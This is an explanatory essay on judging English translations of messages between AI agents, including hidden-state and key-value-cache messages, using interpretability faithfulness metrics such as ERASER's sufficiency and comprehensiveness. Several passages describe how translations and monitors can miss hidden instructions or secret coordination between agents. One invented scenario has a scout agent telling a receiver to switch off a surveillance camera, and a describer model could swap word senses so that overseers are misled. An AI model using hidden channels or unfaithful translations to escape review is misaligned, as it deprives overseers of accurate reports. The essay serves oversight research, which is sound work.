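# Using explanation-faithfulness metrics to judge translations of messages between AI agents

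## What it means for a translation of an agent message to be faithful

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in steps such as searching, writing code, calling other software and deciding what to do next. Developers often split a job among several agents, which then have to pass information to one another. The sender is the agent that produces a message, and the receiver is the agent that reads the message and acts on it. When a message is not in plain English, anyone who wants to oversee the agents needs a translation (a natural-language text offered to people as the meaning of the message) and some reason to believe it.

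Interpretability research, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, has worked on a similar problem for years. Researchers want to know whether a method's explanation of a model's answer reflects what the model used. Many of their tests delete the words that the explanation points to, or keep only those words, and check how the output changes. Whether the same tests make sense for translations depends on what a translation is supposed to be faithful to.

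### Kinds of message

Most agents communicate in text, which is slow to produce but leaves a record that people can inspect afterwards. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of alternatives to text, Liu (2026) calls this record text's decisive advantage.

Some agents use an invented code, which researchers typically produce by training two agents on a game they can win only by communicating with symbols that have no meaning at the start. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025), the sender saw a photograph and sent six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the receiver had to pick the same photograph out of ten. Trained pairs succeeded 70 to 80% of the time, depending on how similar the photographs were, against about 14% for agents that communicated at random. The symbols therefore carried information, although nobody had assigned their meanings.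 Ready-made machine formats pose a milder version of this difficulty. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) mentions an example from 2025, a demonstration in which two agents each detected that the other was a machine and switched to an acoustic protocol.

The remaining kind, the hidden message, consists of a model's internal numbers. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and hands it to the next layer. The model also stores two further lists per token and layer, the keys and values, so that it can refer back to earlier text without recomputing it. This store is the key-value cache. Either one can serve as a message between models:

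- In LatentMAS, the system of Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent reasons by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input, then hands its key-value cache to the next agent, and only the final agent writes any text.
- Interlat, from Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, takes the last-layer hidden states for all the tokens that the sender generated and puts them, through a small trained adapter, into the receiver's input.
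- Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a network that converts one model's key-value cache into a form that fits another model's and merges the two.

Speed is a large part of the appeal of hidden-state messages, and capacity is another. Zou and colleagues report answers about four times faster than with agents that exchange text. Liu puts the maximum a single token can convey at 15 to 17 bits and the raw capacity of a hidden state at more than 40,000, but warns that a richer representation need not hold more useful information. This matters for translation because nobody knows in advance how much of a hidden message is content that a translator should put into words.

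### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the source of the standard vocabulary. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the dangerous case is one that is plausible but unfaithful. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model reached the prediction.

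Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a case very close to that of a translator. Some systems attach a separate text generator to a model and train it on human-written explanations to explain the model's decisions. The generator learns to produce what a person would say. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that plausibility dominates and that there is "no faithfulness guarantee". A translator that learned its English from human examples has the same problem. It will write fluent, sensible sentences about an agent's message whether or not they are true of the message.

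Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against correct answers supplied by people, because a good method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. For messages, this means that if the sender has misread a contract, a faithful translation has to contain the misreading. A translation that corrects the misreading without saying so is worse, even if it reads much better.

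Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree, because an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so will deviate from it somewhere. They ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for particular tasks and inputs. A paragraph of English about a large key-value cache will also leave things out, so it is useful to judge translations by degree too.

### A text the receiver never read

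The classic explanation in this literature is a highlight. For example, a model classifies a customer's email as a complaint, and the explanation marks the words "late" and "refund". Because those words are in the input, a researcher can delete or isolate them and run the model again. The two best-known scores are comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's confidence when the marked words are removed, and sufficiency, which is the drop when only the marked words remain.

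A translation is a new text that a different system writes after the message, and it does not mark parts of the message as a highlight would. The receiver never reads the translation, so deleting a sentence from it does not change what the receiver does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) observes that free-text explanations in general, unlike highlights, cannot be removed from the input to see what changes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) adds that an English description of a model's internal state, written afterwards by another model, cannot influence the answer, whereas a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, can.

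There are therefore three links to test, where a highlight has one.

1. From message to receiver: does the receiver's behaviour depend on what is in the message? An experimenter can withhold the message, alter it, or deliver a swapped message, a real one produced for a different example. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a clean result of this type. When the experimenters replaced a fact that the sender held, the receiver switched to the replacement answer in 72.9% of examples with a small model and in all of them with a larger one on another task. The experiment involved no translation at all.
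2. From message to translation: does the English depend on this particular message, and does it report the content correctly? Here an experimenter can swap the message and see whether the translation changes to match, or try to recover the message from the translation alone.
3. From translation to receiver: would the receiver, given the translation in place of the message, do what it did with the original? This link does not exist in normal operation and has to be built. A receiver that reads English can take the translation directly. Otherwise the experimenter needs a re-encoder, a model that turns the translation back into the agents' own format.

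Jacovi and Goldberg's notion of fidelity is a precedent for testing the link from translation to receiver. An explanation that can produce decisions itself, such as a list of rules, counts as unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's.

A good result on one link does not establish the others. A receiver may depend heavily on its messages while the translator writes nearly the same bland sentence for all of them. A receiver may also behave identically with message and translation because the translator, a capable language model, worked out the answer itself. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for language models that describe internal states. The description may come from the describer's own knowledge, so controls have to separate that knowledge from information in the internal states. A correct translation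 can also fail the test. If a re-encoder produces numbers unlike any in the receiver's training, the receiver may go wrong even though the English was right.

Sun describes a test for free-text explanations that inserts a word into the model's input instead of deleting parts of the explanation. If the model's prediction changes, a faithful explanation should mention the word. A version for messages would change one fact the sender knows, confirm that the receiver acts differently, and check that the translation reports the new fact. This would cover the first two links in one experiment without a re-encoder. It would only detect omissions of facts that the experimenter chose to change.

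### Faithful to what

A faithful translation reflects what the message carries, which could mean what the sender encoded, what the receiver acts on, or what a human overseer needs to know. Suppose a message encodes a price and the sender's doubt about that price, the receiver acts on the price alone, and the overseer most needs to know about the doubt. A translation that gives only the price is faithful to the receiver's use of the message, but it is an incomplete account of what the sender encoded and doesn't tell the overseer about the doubt.

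It is well documented that a message can contain information the receiver never uses. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) therefore measure separately whether a property of the sender can be read from a hidden message and whether the receiver responds when the message changes. Older work on invented codes calls these signalling and listening.

*Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* (Wenzel, 2026) shows how much this matters for a translation. Wenzel used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that finds recurring patterns in a model's internal numbers, to break hidden states into separate features, and found that 88% of the features were lost when the states were converted to text and back. That is a terrible translation if judged by what the sender encoded. But the lost features mostly reflected surface form, and agents that exchanged hidden states never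 did better than agents that exchanged text on the tasks Wenzel tried. Those tasks concerned concepts across languages, and Wenzel thinks harder ones might show a difference. Still, a translator that tried to put all of those features into English would overwhelm the reader with material that made no difference to these tasks.

Faithfulness can also be defined by the beliefs a message induces, which are not quite what the sender encoded or what the receiver does. Andreas, Dragan and Klein, in *Translating Neuralese* (2017), count two messages as alike in meaning when they induce similar beliefs about the world.

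The clearest measurements of failure are for the overseer's standard. Denamganaï studied natural language autoencoders, pairs of models in which one describes a hidden state in English and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description. The hidden states came from single models in conversation, not from messages between agents, but the question is the same. Monitors had to either identify which conversation a short account described or pick the true account of a conversation over alternatives with one or two false claims. A score of 0% means a monitor did no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% means it ranked the options perfectly. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, monitors that used the descriptions or the hidden states themselves scored 58 to 74% at identifying the conversation. A language model reading the descriptions scored 12% at picking the true account, but more than 90%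 when given the transcript. An overseer with such a description would know roughly what the conversation was about but could easily be wrong about what was said.

Denamganaï also proves that a good reconstruction cannot rule this out. Suppose the describing model consistently used English words in the wrong senses, such as "approve" for "reject", and its partner reversed the substitution before rebuilding the state. The reconstruction scores would not change, but a person who took the words at face value would be misled.

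How well overseers perform with a translation is worth measuring, but it does not show whether the translation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the explanations would contain nothing true about the model.

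Erasure tests remove part of an input and measure how the output changes. Because they measure the receiver's output, they mainly show what the receiver acts on. They cannot detect anything in the message that this receiver ignores, including an instruction meant for an agent further down the chain. This is a serious gap for an overseer worried about agents coordinating secretly, and a better score on the same test would not close it.

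### Tests of translations so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to score translations of agent messages directly with sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Liu's survey covers eighteen works on hidden messages and related exchanges, up to mid-July 2026. Its research agenda proposes no test of translations, though it does call for benchmarks that check whether agents' visible and hidden messages agree. Zhang and Emu note that developers evaluate these systems mainly by how well the agents do on the final task, which does not assess the content of the messages.

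Wang and colleagues come closest, with a set-up in which a sender passes a key-value cache to a receiver and also publishes a statement of its commitments. The auditor breaks the statement into factual questions, and a small trained model answers them from a compressed copy of the cache. The system raises an alarm if the answers fit the public statement too poorly. With the threshold set for false alarms on about 5% of honest messages, it caught 93.1% of substituted ones. This is good evidence that someone can read specific facts out of a hidden message. However, the messages were synthetic, and the small model chooses among answers to set questions, so it would not reveal a topic that no question covered. Wang and colleagues also point out that reading information from a model's states does not establish that the model uses it.

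Levy and colleagues produced full English translations of the agents' six-symbol code. They scored the translations against the photographs and against captions that people had written for them. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, this leans towards measuring plausibility, since a faithful translation would lose points whenever the sender misdescribed its photograph. The problem is harder in the version of the game where all ten photographs show the same kind of object, such as giraffes. The agents still found the right photograph 70% of the time, so their messages must have carried some detail that set one giraffe apart from the others. Levy and colleagues report that the translations captured the main objects but missed some of the fine detail. "A giraffe standing in a field" could match the caption well and leave out everything the receiver used. The study did not test for this by giving the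 translations to the receiver.

The case for applying sufficiency and comprehensiveness to translated messages therefore has to rely on related experiments, most of which test only one of the three links.

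## Sufficiency and comprehensiveness in the ERASER benchmark

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness took their current form in *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that classify text. It brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, and proposed a common set of scores for comparing explanations across them. Researchers still use both scores, as in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), which says they are widely recognised as reliable.

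### What the human marks can show

ERASER stands for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning. A rationale, or highlight, is the part of an input that someone offers as the reason for an answer. The inputs in ERASER's seven datasets vary widely in length. In e-SNLI, a model reads two sentences, about 16 tokens on average, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In Evidence Inference, it reads a full article about a clinical trial, about 4,800 tokens, and decides whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. The other five datasets cover film reviews, fact-checking, reading comprehension, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages and commonsense questions.

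Annotators agreed fairly well about which text to mark. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues report it. Annotators often marked only enough text to justify the answer, so the team commissioned annotations that marked all the supporting text for some of the test data in three datasets.

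Some of ERASER's scores compare a model's rationale with a human one, for example by counting a match when the tokens marked in both make up more than half of the tokens marked in either. These scores measure only plausibility. Suppose a film-review classifier relies on a director's name because that director's films usually get bad reviews, but its explanation marks "tedious" and "badly acted". If a person marked the same words, the explanation would match the human rationale perfectly but still be wrong about which words the model relied on.

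### The two formulas

For faithfulness, ERASER uses erasure tests. Let x be the input, f(x) the model's confidence in the answer it gives for x, and r the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

Both metrics use the model's confidence in its original answer. If the model classified a review as positive, f(r) is its confidence in "positive" when given only r, even if "negative" now scores higher. High comprehensiveness means the model needed the marked words for its answer, and low sufficiency means those words were nearly enough by themselves.

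Both metrics depend heavily on the length of the rationale. A rationale that consists of the whole input has a perfect sufficiency of 0, and removing it leaves the model with no input. Many explanation methods also give every token an importance score without choosing a fixed set of words. DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness at each length, and average the results for each metric. Percentages make long and short documents easier to compare, though in e-SNLI 1% or 5% of a typical input is less than one token.

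The table gives some of the ERASER results. Attention weights determine how much each token counts when a model combines them. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The random rows show the results when the importance scores are arbitrary. Agreement with people is scored from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Source of importance scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
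|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
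| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, which the model classified almost perfectly, attention agreed best with the human annotations, but LIME did better on both faithfulness scores. The most plausible explanations were therefore not the most faithful. The gap between plausibility and faithfulness looks even wider on Evidence Inference, where attention scored 0.506 for agreement, against 0.014 for the random baseline, but about zero for comprehensiveness. That result is harder to interpret because the model was poor at the task and may hardly have used the text.

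The random rows also show that the raw numbers mean little without a control. A sufficiency of 0.12 would be good on film reviews, but random importance scores achieve the same value on FEVER.

DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question and say that they do not favour any one of their scores over the others.

### Sufficiency for a translation

Let m be the message, t its translation, and f the receiver's confidence in the action it takes after reading m. Everything else in the receiver's input stays the same. Sufficiency becomes f(m) − f(t) if the receiver reads the translation as text, or f(m) − f(E(t)) if the translation has to go through a re-encoder E.

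ERASER's metrics are defined for models that pick from a short list of answers, but an agent may write a page of code or a long plan. Any particular output of that length has a tiny probability, so an experimenter would have to sort the receiver's outputs into a few kinds of action and measure the probability of each kind.

The controls carry over naturally to translations. One is the receiver's confidence with no message. If the receiver would choose the same action with probability 0.80 without a message and 0.85 with the translation, the translation has added little. The counterpart of random importance scores is the translation of a swapped message. It is as fluent as the right translation and covers a similar subject, so it shows how much of the score comes from giving the receiver any sensible English.

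Unlike a rationale, which is a piece of the input, a translation can contain information that was never in the message. A translator that solves the task itself can therefore get an excellent sufficiency score without translating much of the message.

When sufficiency is used to judge a translation, a lower score is better only down to zero, and a negative score is a warning sign. In ERASER, some models had negative scores because they were more confident when they read a fragment than when they read the whole text. LIME's rationales on one reading-comprehension dataset had a sufficiency of −0.079. A receiver that is more confident after reading the English than after reading the original message may have read a translation that left out the sender's doubts.

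A sufficiency test also depends on how the translation reaches the receiver. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that writes a free-text explanation and then uses it to choose an answer, much as a receiver would use a translation. The system scored 92.9% on e-SNLI, close to the 93.1% of the best model it was compared with. But its final component takes in the explanation as a hidden state, together with the original input. Because the hidden state may contain more than the words do, the component could give the right answer even if the words were poor. A fair sufficiency test for a translation has to pass on only the words from the translator.

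A re-encoder makes this harder to guarantee, because if it has learned what the sender usually says, it can supply content that is missing from the English. Running the re-encoder on an empty or generic translation would show how much it contributes by itself.

### Comprehensiveness and the alignment problem

Comprehensiveness measures how much the receiver's output changes when the experimenter removes the explained part of its input. A highlight is itself the part to remove, but with a translation the experimenter must first work out which parts of the message m each English sentence accounts for. Without this alignment, the score, f(m) − f(m without the translated parts), can't be calculated.

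A rough alignment is feasible when the message is text, such as French or a compressed shorthand, since translators of human languages routinely match phrases. Alignment is harder for an invented code. If the third symbol always names a colour, an experimenter can remove the colour. But two trained agents may develop a code in which the meaning of each symbol depends on the others, or in which only the whole sequence has meaning.

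A hidden message supplies no alignment. It has one position for each token that the sender processed, but the numbers at the position of "refund" are not necessarily the part about the refund. DeYoung and colleagues explain, in discussing attention, that a model mixes its inputs together as it processes them, so a weight on an internal state does not translate into a weight on the word at that position. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) similarly notes that in BERT, a widely used language model, the hidden state of each token depends on all the others. Blanking out the "refund" position may therefore leave information about the refund in neighbouring positions. The blanked message is also an out-of-distribution input, so confidence may drop even if the refund did not matter.

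An experimenter can avoid this problem by withholding a fact from the sender and having it write a new message, which requires no alignment. The receiver then gets a natural message without the fact, but the method only covers facts that the experimenter thinks to withhold.

### An extension to free-text explanations

Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, tried to get an alignment automatically for explanations of answers about images. In the system studied, one part reads a picture and a question and gives an answer. The other writes a sentence explaining the answer, such as "They are holding tennis rackets" for the answer "tennis".

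The explanation sentence is not part of the input, so Ambsdorf's thesis uses the attribution method Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each word of the question and each region of the picture influenced the explanation. It takes the most influential 1% to 50% of these inputs as the rationale and applies the usual formulas to the part of the system that answers the question. Sufficiency is good if the system keeps its answer when given only the rationale, and comprehensiveness is good if it no longer reaches that answer when the rationale is removed.

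The equivalent for a message would be to find which positions influenced the translator, then keep only those positions or delete them before the receiver reads the message. This would be practical even for a key-value cache, but it requires two assumptions.

Ambsdorf explicitly states the first assumption, that attribution methods must identify the important inputs "reliably and precisely". The thesis acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether they do. The other assumption is that an explanation is about whatever influenced it. The calculation doesn't use the explanation's wording, so "the man is riding a horse" and "the man is not riding a horse" would get the same scores if the same words and image regions had led to both. Some of the wording may not come from the input. In one of Ambsdorf's examples, the explanation of a snowboarding picture mentions snow, although the attribution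 method found influence only from the snowboarder.

The results give little reason to trust the extended scores. Ambsdorf compared several versions of the explainer, including one that received only the question and the answer, without the picture or the internal features of the answering part. This version should have been the least faithful, and its explanations did include details that were not in the pictures. Yet it had the best (lowest) sufficiency for the language input on both datasets, with 0.129 on one, compared with 0.171 to 0.221 for the other versions, and 0.097 on the other, compared with 0.160 to 0.186. Its comprehensiveness was middling to good.

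A translator could do well in the same way without reading the message. It would only need to know the receiver's task and what the receiver did, and then write a sensible account that drew on the same facts.

### An invented example: three doors

In an invented example, a receiver has to choose between doors A, B and C. A scout sends it a hidden message saying that the guard has left door B and that the receiver should switch off the camera in the corridor behind that door.

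Given the message, the receiver picks door B out of three doors with probability 0.90. Given only the translation, it picks B with probability 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. When the experimenter removes the translated parts of the message, the probability falls to 0.35, close to chance, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Both scores look good, because sufficiency should be low and comprehensiveness high, but three quite different translations could have produced them.

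| Translation | Fault | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The guard has left door B, so take it. Then switch off the corridor camera." | None | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| "Doors A and C are on fire, so take door B. Then switch off the corridor camera." | False reason | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| "The guard has left door B, so take it." | Leaves out the camera | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The false translation about a fire gives the receiver an equally good reason to take door B, so its confidence is the same. Comprehensiveness does not detect the error if the translation is aligned with the message by location, as Ambsdorf's method would do, because the translator wrote the false sentence from the same stretch of the message and the experimenter therefore deletes the same stretch. Aligning by content would show that nothing in the message is about a fire, but an experimenter who could do that could already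 read the message and would have little need for the test. An overseer who believed the translation would worry about a fire and would not ask why the scout was watching guards.

The translation that omits the camera scores well because both scores measure only the choice of door, which the camera doesn't affect. Suppose the experimenter also followed the receiver into the corridor and found that it switched off the camera with probability 0.95 after the real message and 0.02 after the short translation. Sufficiency for that action would be 0.93, a very poor score, and the omission would be obvious. So the test can detect that a delayed instruction is missing, but only if the experimenter runs the receiver for long enough and scores the right behaviour. If the instruction applies only in a rare situation, most test runs won't reach it.

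Changing a fact would be a better way to expose the false reason. The experimenter could put the guard back at door B and have the scout send a new message. If the translation still mentioned fires, the experimenter could tell that the reason was false.

### When the scores disagree

Even for ordinary highlights, the scores often contradict one another. Chan and colleagues give the example of a film-review classifier applied to the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They ranked four explanations of its output by sufficiency, and again by the share of words that must be removed, most important first, before the classifier changes its answer. LIME's explanation came last by sufficiency and first by the second measure, while the reverse was true of an explanation based on removing one word at a time.

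Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also disagree with each other, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove it with a small constructed model. It has four input features. Rescaled to probabilities, its confidence is 1.00 when all four are present. Take two explanations, one that selects features 2 and 3 and one that selects features 3 and 4:

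| Features selected | Confidence with only these | Confidence without these | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first explanation is more faithful than the second by sufficiency but less faithful by comprehensiveness. The model behaves reasonably, in that adding a feature never lowers its confidence. The proof also includes infidelity, which measures how well the importance scores predict changes in the output when features change. The version used there removes one feature at a time. An explanation that is perfect by infidelity ranks last of three on both ERASER scores.

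The two metrics also disagree in practice. In the ERASER results for e-SNLI, attention scores slightly better than random on comprehensiveness and clearly worse than random on sufficiency. Ambsdorf found a correlation of 0.007 between the two extended scores for the language input across the examples in one dataset. Other tests of free-text explanations disagree as well. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations of commonsense answers from four language models, and the verdicts conflicted in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected if both verdicts were random.

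*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) points out that researchers average sufficiency and comprehensiveness separately over a dataset, so good averages on both do not show that any single example scores well on both. Anyone who scores translations should therefore report both scores together for each message.

One defense of the scores is that, whatever their faults, they do better than the alternatives. Chan and colleagues assembled 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination of three datasets and two models. Each pair had one explanation from a real method and one made of random importance scores. They counted how often each of six measures rated the real explanation as more faithful. Comprehensiveness did so in about 76% of pairs and sufficiency in about 74%. The measure that had contradicted sufficiency on the cop-story sentence managed about 66%. The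 ERASER scores also needed only five runs of the model per explanation, while some of the other measures needed 87 on average.

This is evidence that the scores detect something. But guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the scores were still wrong about one pair in four when compared against random highlights, the easiest comparison possible. Chan and colleagues also had to assume that the real methods were more faithful than random highlights, and two of the six methods work much as the scores do, by altering the input and observing the output. A score for translations needs to distinguish a faithful translation from one that is fluent, sensible and false, and success against random highlights is very little evidence that it can.

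The other reply, from Shanklin and colleagues, is that the two scores should be expected to disagree. A highlight could mean that the answer depends on the marked words, or that those words are enough to support the answer. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, and each claim can be accurate or inaccurate regardless of the other. On this view, the scores measure different properties, and the right choice between them depends on what people will use the explanation for. Sun similarly concludes that no single metric is enough for every task.

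Suppose the scout's message is redundant, indicating door B in two different ways, and the translator reports only one of them. The translation is sufficient because the reported part alone leads the receiver to door B, but it is not comprehensive because the receiver still finds door B after the experimenter deletes that part. The two scores differ, and both are correct, because they measure different properties of the translation.

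This reply is persuasive for highlights, the explanations Shanklin and colleagues discuss, and useful for translations too. If a developer plans to replace the agents' private format with English, sufficiency is the right measure, because the receiver must be able to do its job from the English. If an overseer plans to block a dangerous part of a message, comprehensiveness is more relevant. An overseer who reads translations to look for hidden instructions relies on another claim, that the message contains nothing important beyond what the English reports. To test that, an experimenter would deliver only the untranslated remainder and check whether the receiver does anything, then or later, that it would not have done without a message. This test still requires an alignment, and it does not address the false story about the fire.

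## What erasing input does to a model: the experiments of Hase and colleagues

If an experimenter delivers only the untranslated part of a message, the receiver gets an input that no sender would have produced. All erasure tests have this problem. For example, a model trained on whole film reviews has never had to learn how to handle a review with half the words missing. Researchers widely agree that scores based on such out-of-distribution inputs are suspect, but they disagree about why and propose different remedies. Most of the remedies change the model, which is a problem when the purpose is to find out what a particular agent does.

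### Lost information or a strange input

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made the standard complaint about deletion tests. A model may do worse after a deletion because the deleted parts were informative or because it failed to cope with a damaged input, and we cannot tell which from the size of the drop.

They used ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to show how much accuracy can fall because of the damage itself rather than the lost information. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its accuracy was 76.68%. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the classifier on pictures damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information for most of the right answers, and the original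 model's accuracy fell mostly because the damaged pictures were unfamiliar to it.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, the experimenter ranks the pixels of every training and test picture by importance and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The experimenter then trains a model from scratch on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The better the explanation method, the faster accuracy should fall as more pixels are replaced.

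Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as they deleted features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had deleted 75% of the features and started on the informative ones. When they applied ROAR to real images, several popular explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

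Strange inputs can also make a correct explanation look bad. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) studied models that classify graphs, including molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. The fragment that makes a molecule toxic is the right explanation for the answer "toxic". But when the model received such fragments alone, it processed them much like non-toxic molecules and classified them as non-toxic. On another dataset, the explanation with the best faithfulness score was the correct one reversed, with the least important connections marked as the most important.

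Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of ROAR, which is that the retrained model is not the one whose explanations they set out to test. They argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have carried the same information.

Retraining can also reveal the answer through the erasure itself. If an explanation method blanks out exactly the pixels that make up a bird, a new model trained on such images can learn to recognise the bird from the shape of the hole.

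### Why the score may not mean what readers think

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that erasing input causes problems but reject this account of why. If one trained model becomes less confident about one input after the experimenter replaces some words, they see no ambiguity about the cause, because nothing else changed. Training on inputs with gaps might have led to a different answer, but it would also have produced a different model.

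Their own objection is that people can misread the score. A reader who learns that "tedious" was important to a classification expects this to reflect how the model learned to treat the word as evidence. But on an erased input, the result also depends on factors unrelated to the word, such as the model's prior (the leanings that come from its design and settings rather than the data) and the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

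They illustrate this with a simple classifier. A developer trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, an experimenter replaces it with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Each input is one word long, so every erased input is the same single mask token. The classifier must still label this input positive or negative, even though BERT was trained to predict the words behind mask tokens and never saw a mask token with a sentiment label.

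Suppose that, once the word is erased, the classifier happens to answer "positive" with confidence 0.80. If it was 0.95 confident that "wonderful" is positive, marking that word scores a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. If it was equally confident that "awful" is negative, marking that word scores 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. "Awful" appears five times as important, although the classifier handles both words equally well and a different random seed could have reversed the result.

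This is a better argument than Hooker's for anyone who wants to know about one particular model. It holds even though the model did become less confident, because the drop was partly due to causes that someone reading the score would not guess.

### What the experiments found

Hase and colleagues first tested whether the way of removing words matters. They trained BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, on two tasks, with ten random seeds for each combination. The tasks were SNLI, the sentence-pair task on which e-SNLI is based, and SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in one of five ways and recorded how far accuracy fell:

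- replacing each token with the mask token;
- leaving the token in place but blocking the model's attention to it;
- cutting the token out and closing the gap;
- replacing the numbers that represent the token with zeros;
- having a language model fill the gaps with likely words several times, and combining the classifier's answers.

Each method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy had to come from the method. The mask token and blocked attention did best. With BERT on SST-2, using zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask token. Filling the gaps with likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of more unusual input, but another reason here may be that a fluent filler can add false evidence, for example by turning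 "a ___ film" into "a dull film".

They then tried a remedy they call counterfactual training. For every training example, they added a copy with the same correct answer that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on erased inputs, measured with BERT on SNLI, improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods nearly disappeared.

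The change in training also greatly affected explanation scores. The table gives sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points, where lower is better. Random search tries many random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. Anchors looks for a set of words that almost always produces the same answer.

| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Training on erased inputs |
|---|---|---|
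| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

With ordinary training, random search could find fragments that made the model slightly more confident than the whole input did. Hase and colleagues explain that when all fragments are unfamiliar to the model, it is easier to find one that drives its confidence to an extreme. The ranking of the methods also changed, with Anchors beating LIME by 8 points on the ordinary models and losing to it by 4 points on the others.

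Sufficiency under random search changed much less on the other datasets than on SNLI, although comprehensiveness worsened on all of them, by up to 24 points. The two columns also describe different models, so some of the change may reflect a real difference in what they use. A model trained on thousands of two-word fragments with all three possible answers can be expected to make uncertain predictions from two words. The evidence is also more direct for the effects of training and removal method than for the effect of the seed, which Hase and colleagues mostly infer from the known sensitivity of neural networks to their starting weights. They say their remedy is not guaranteed to eliminate that effect.

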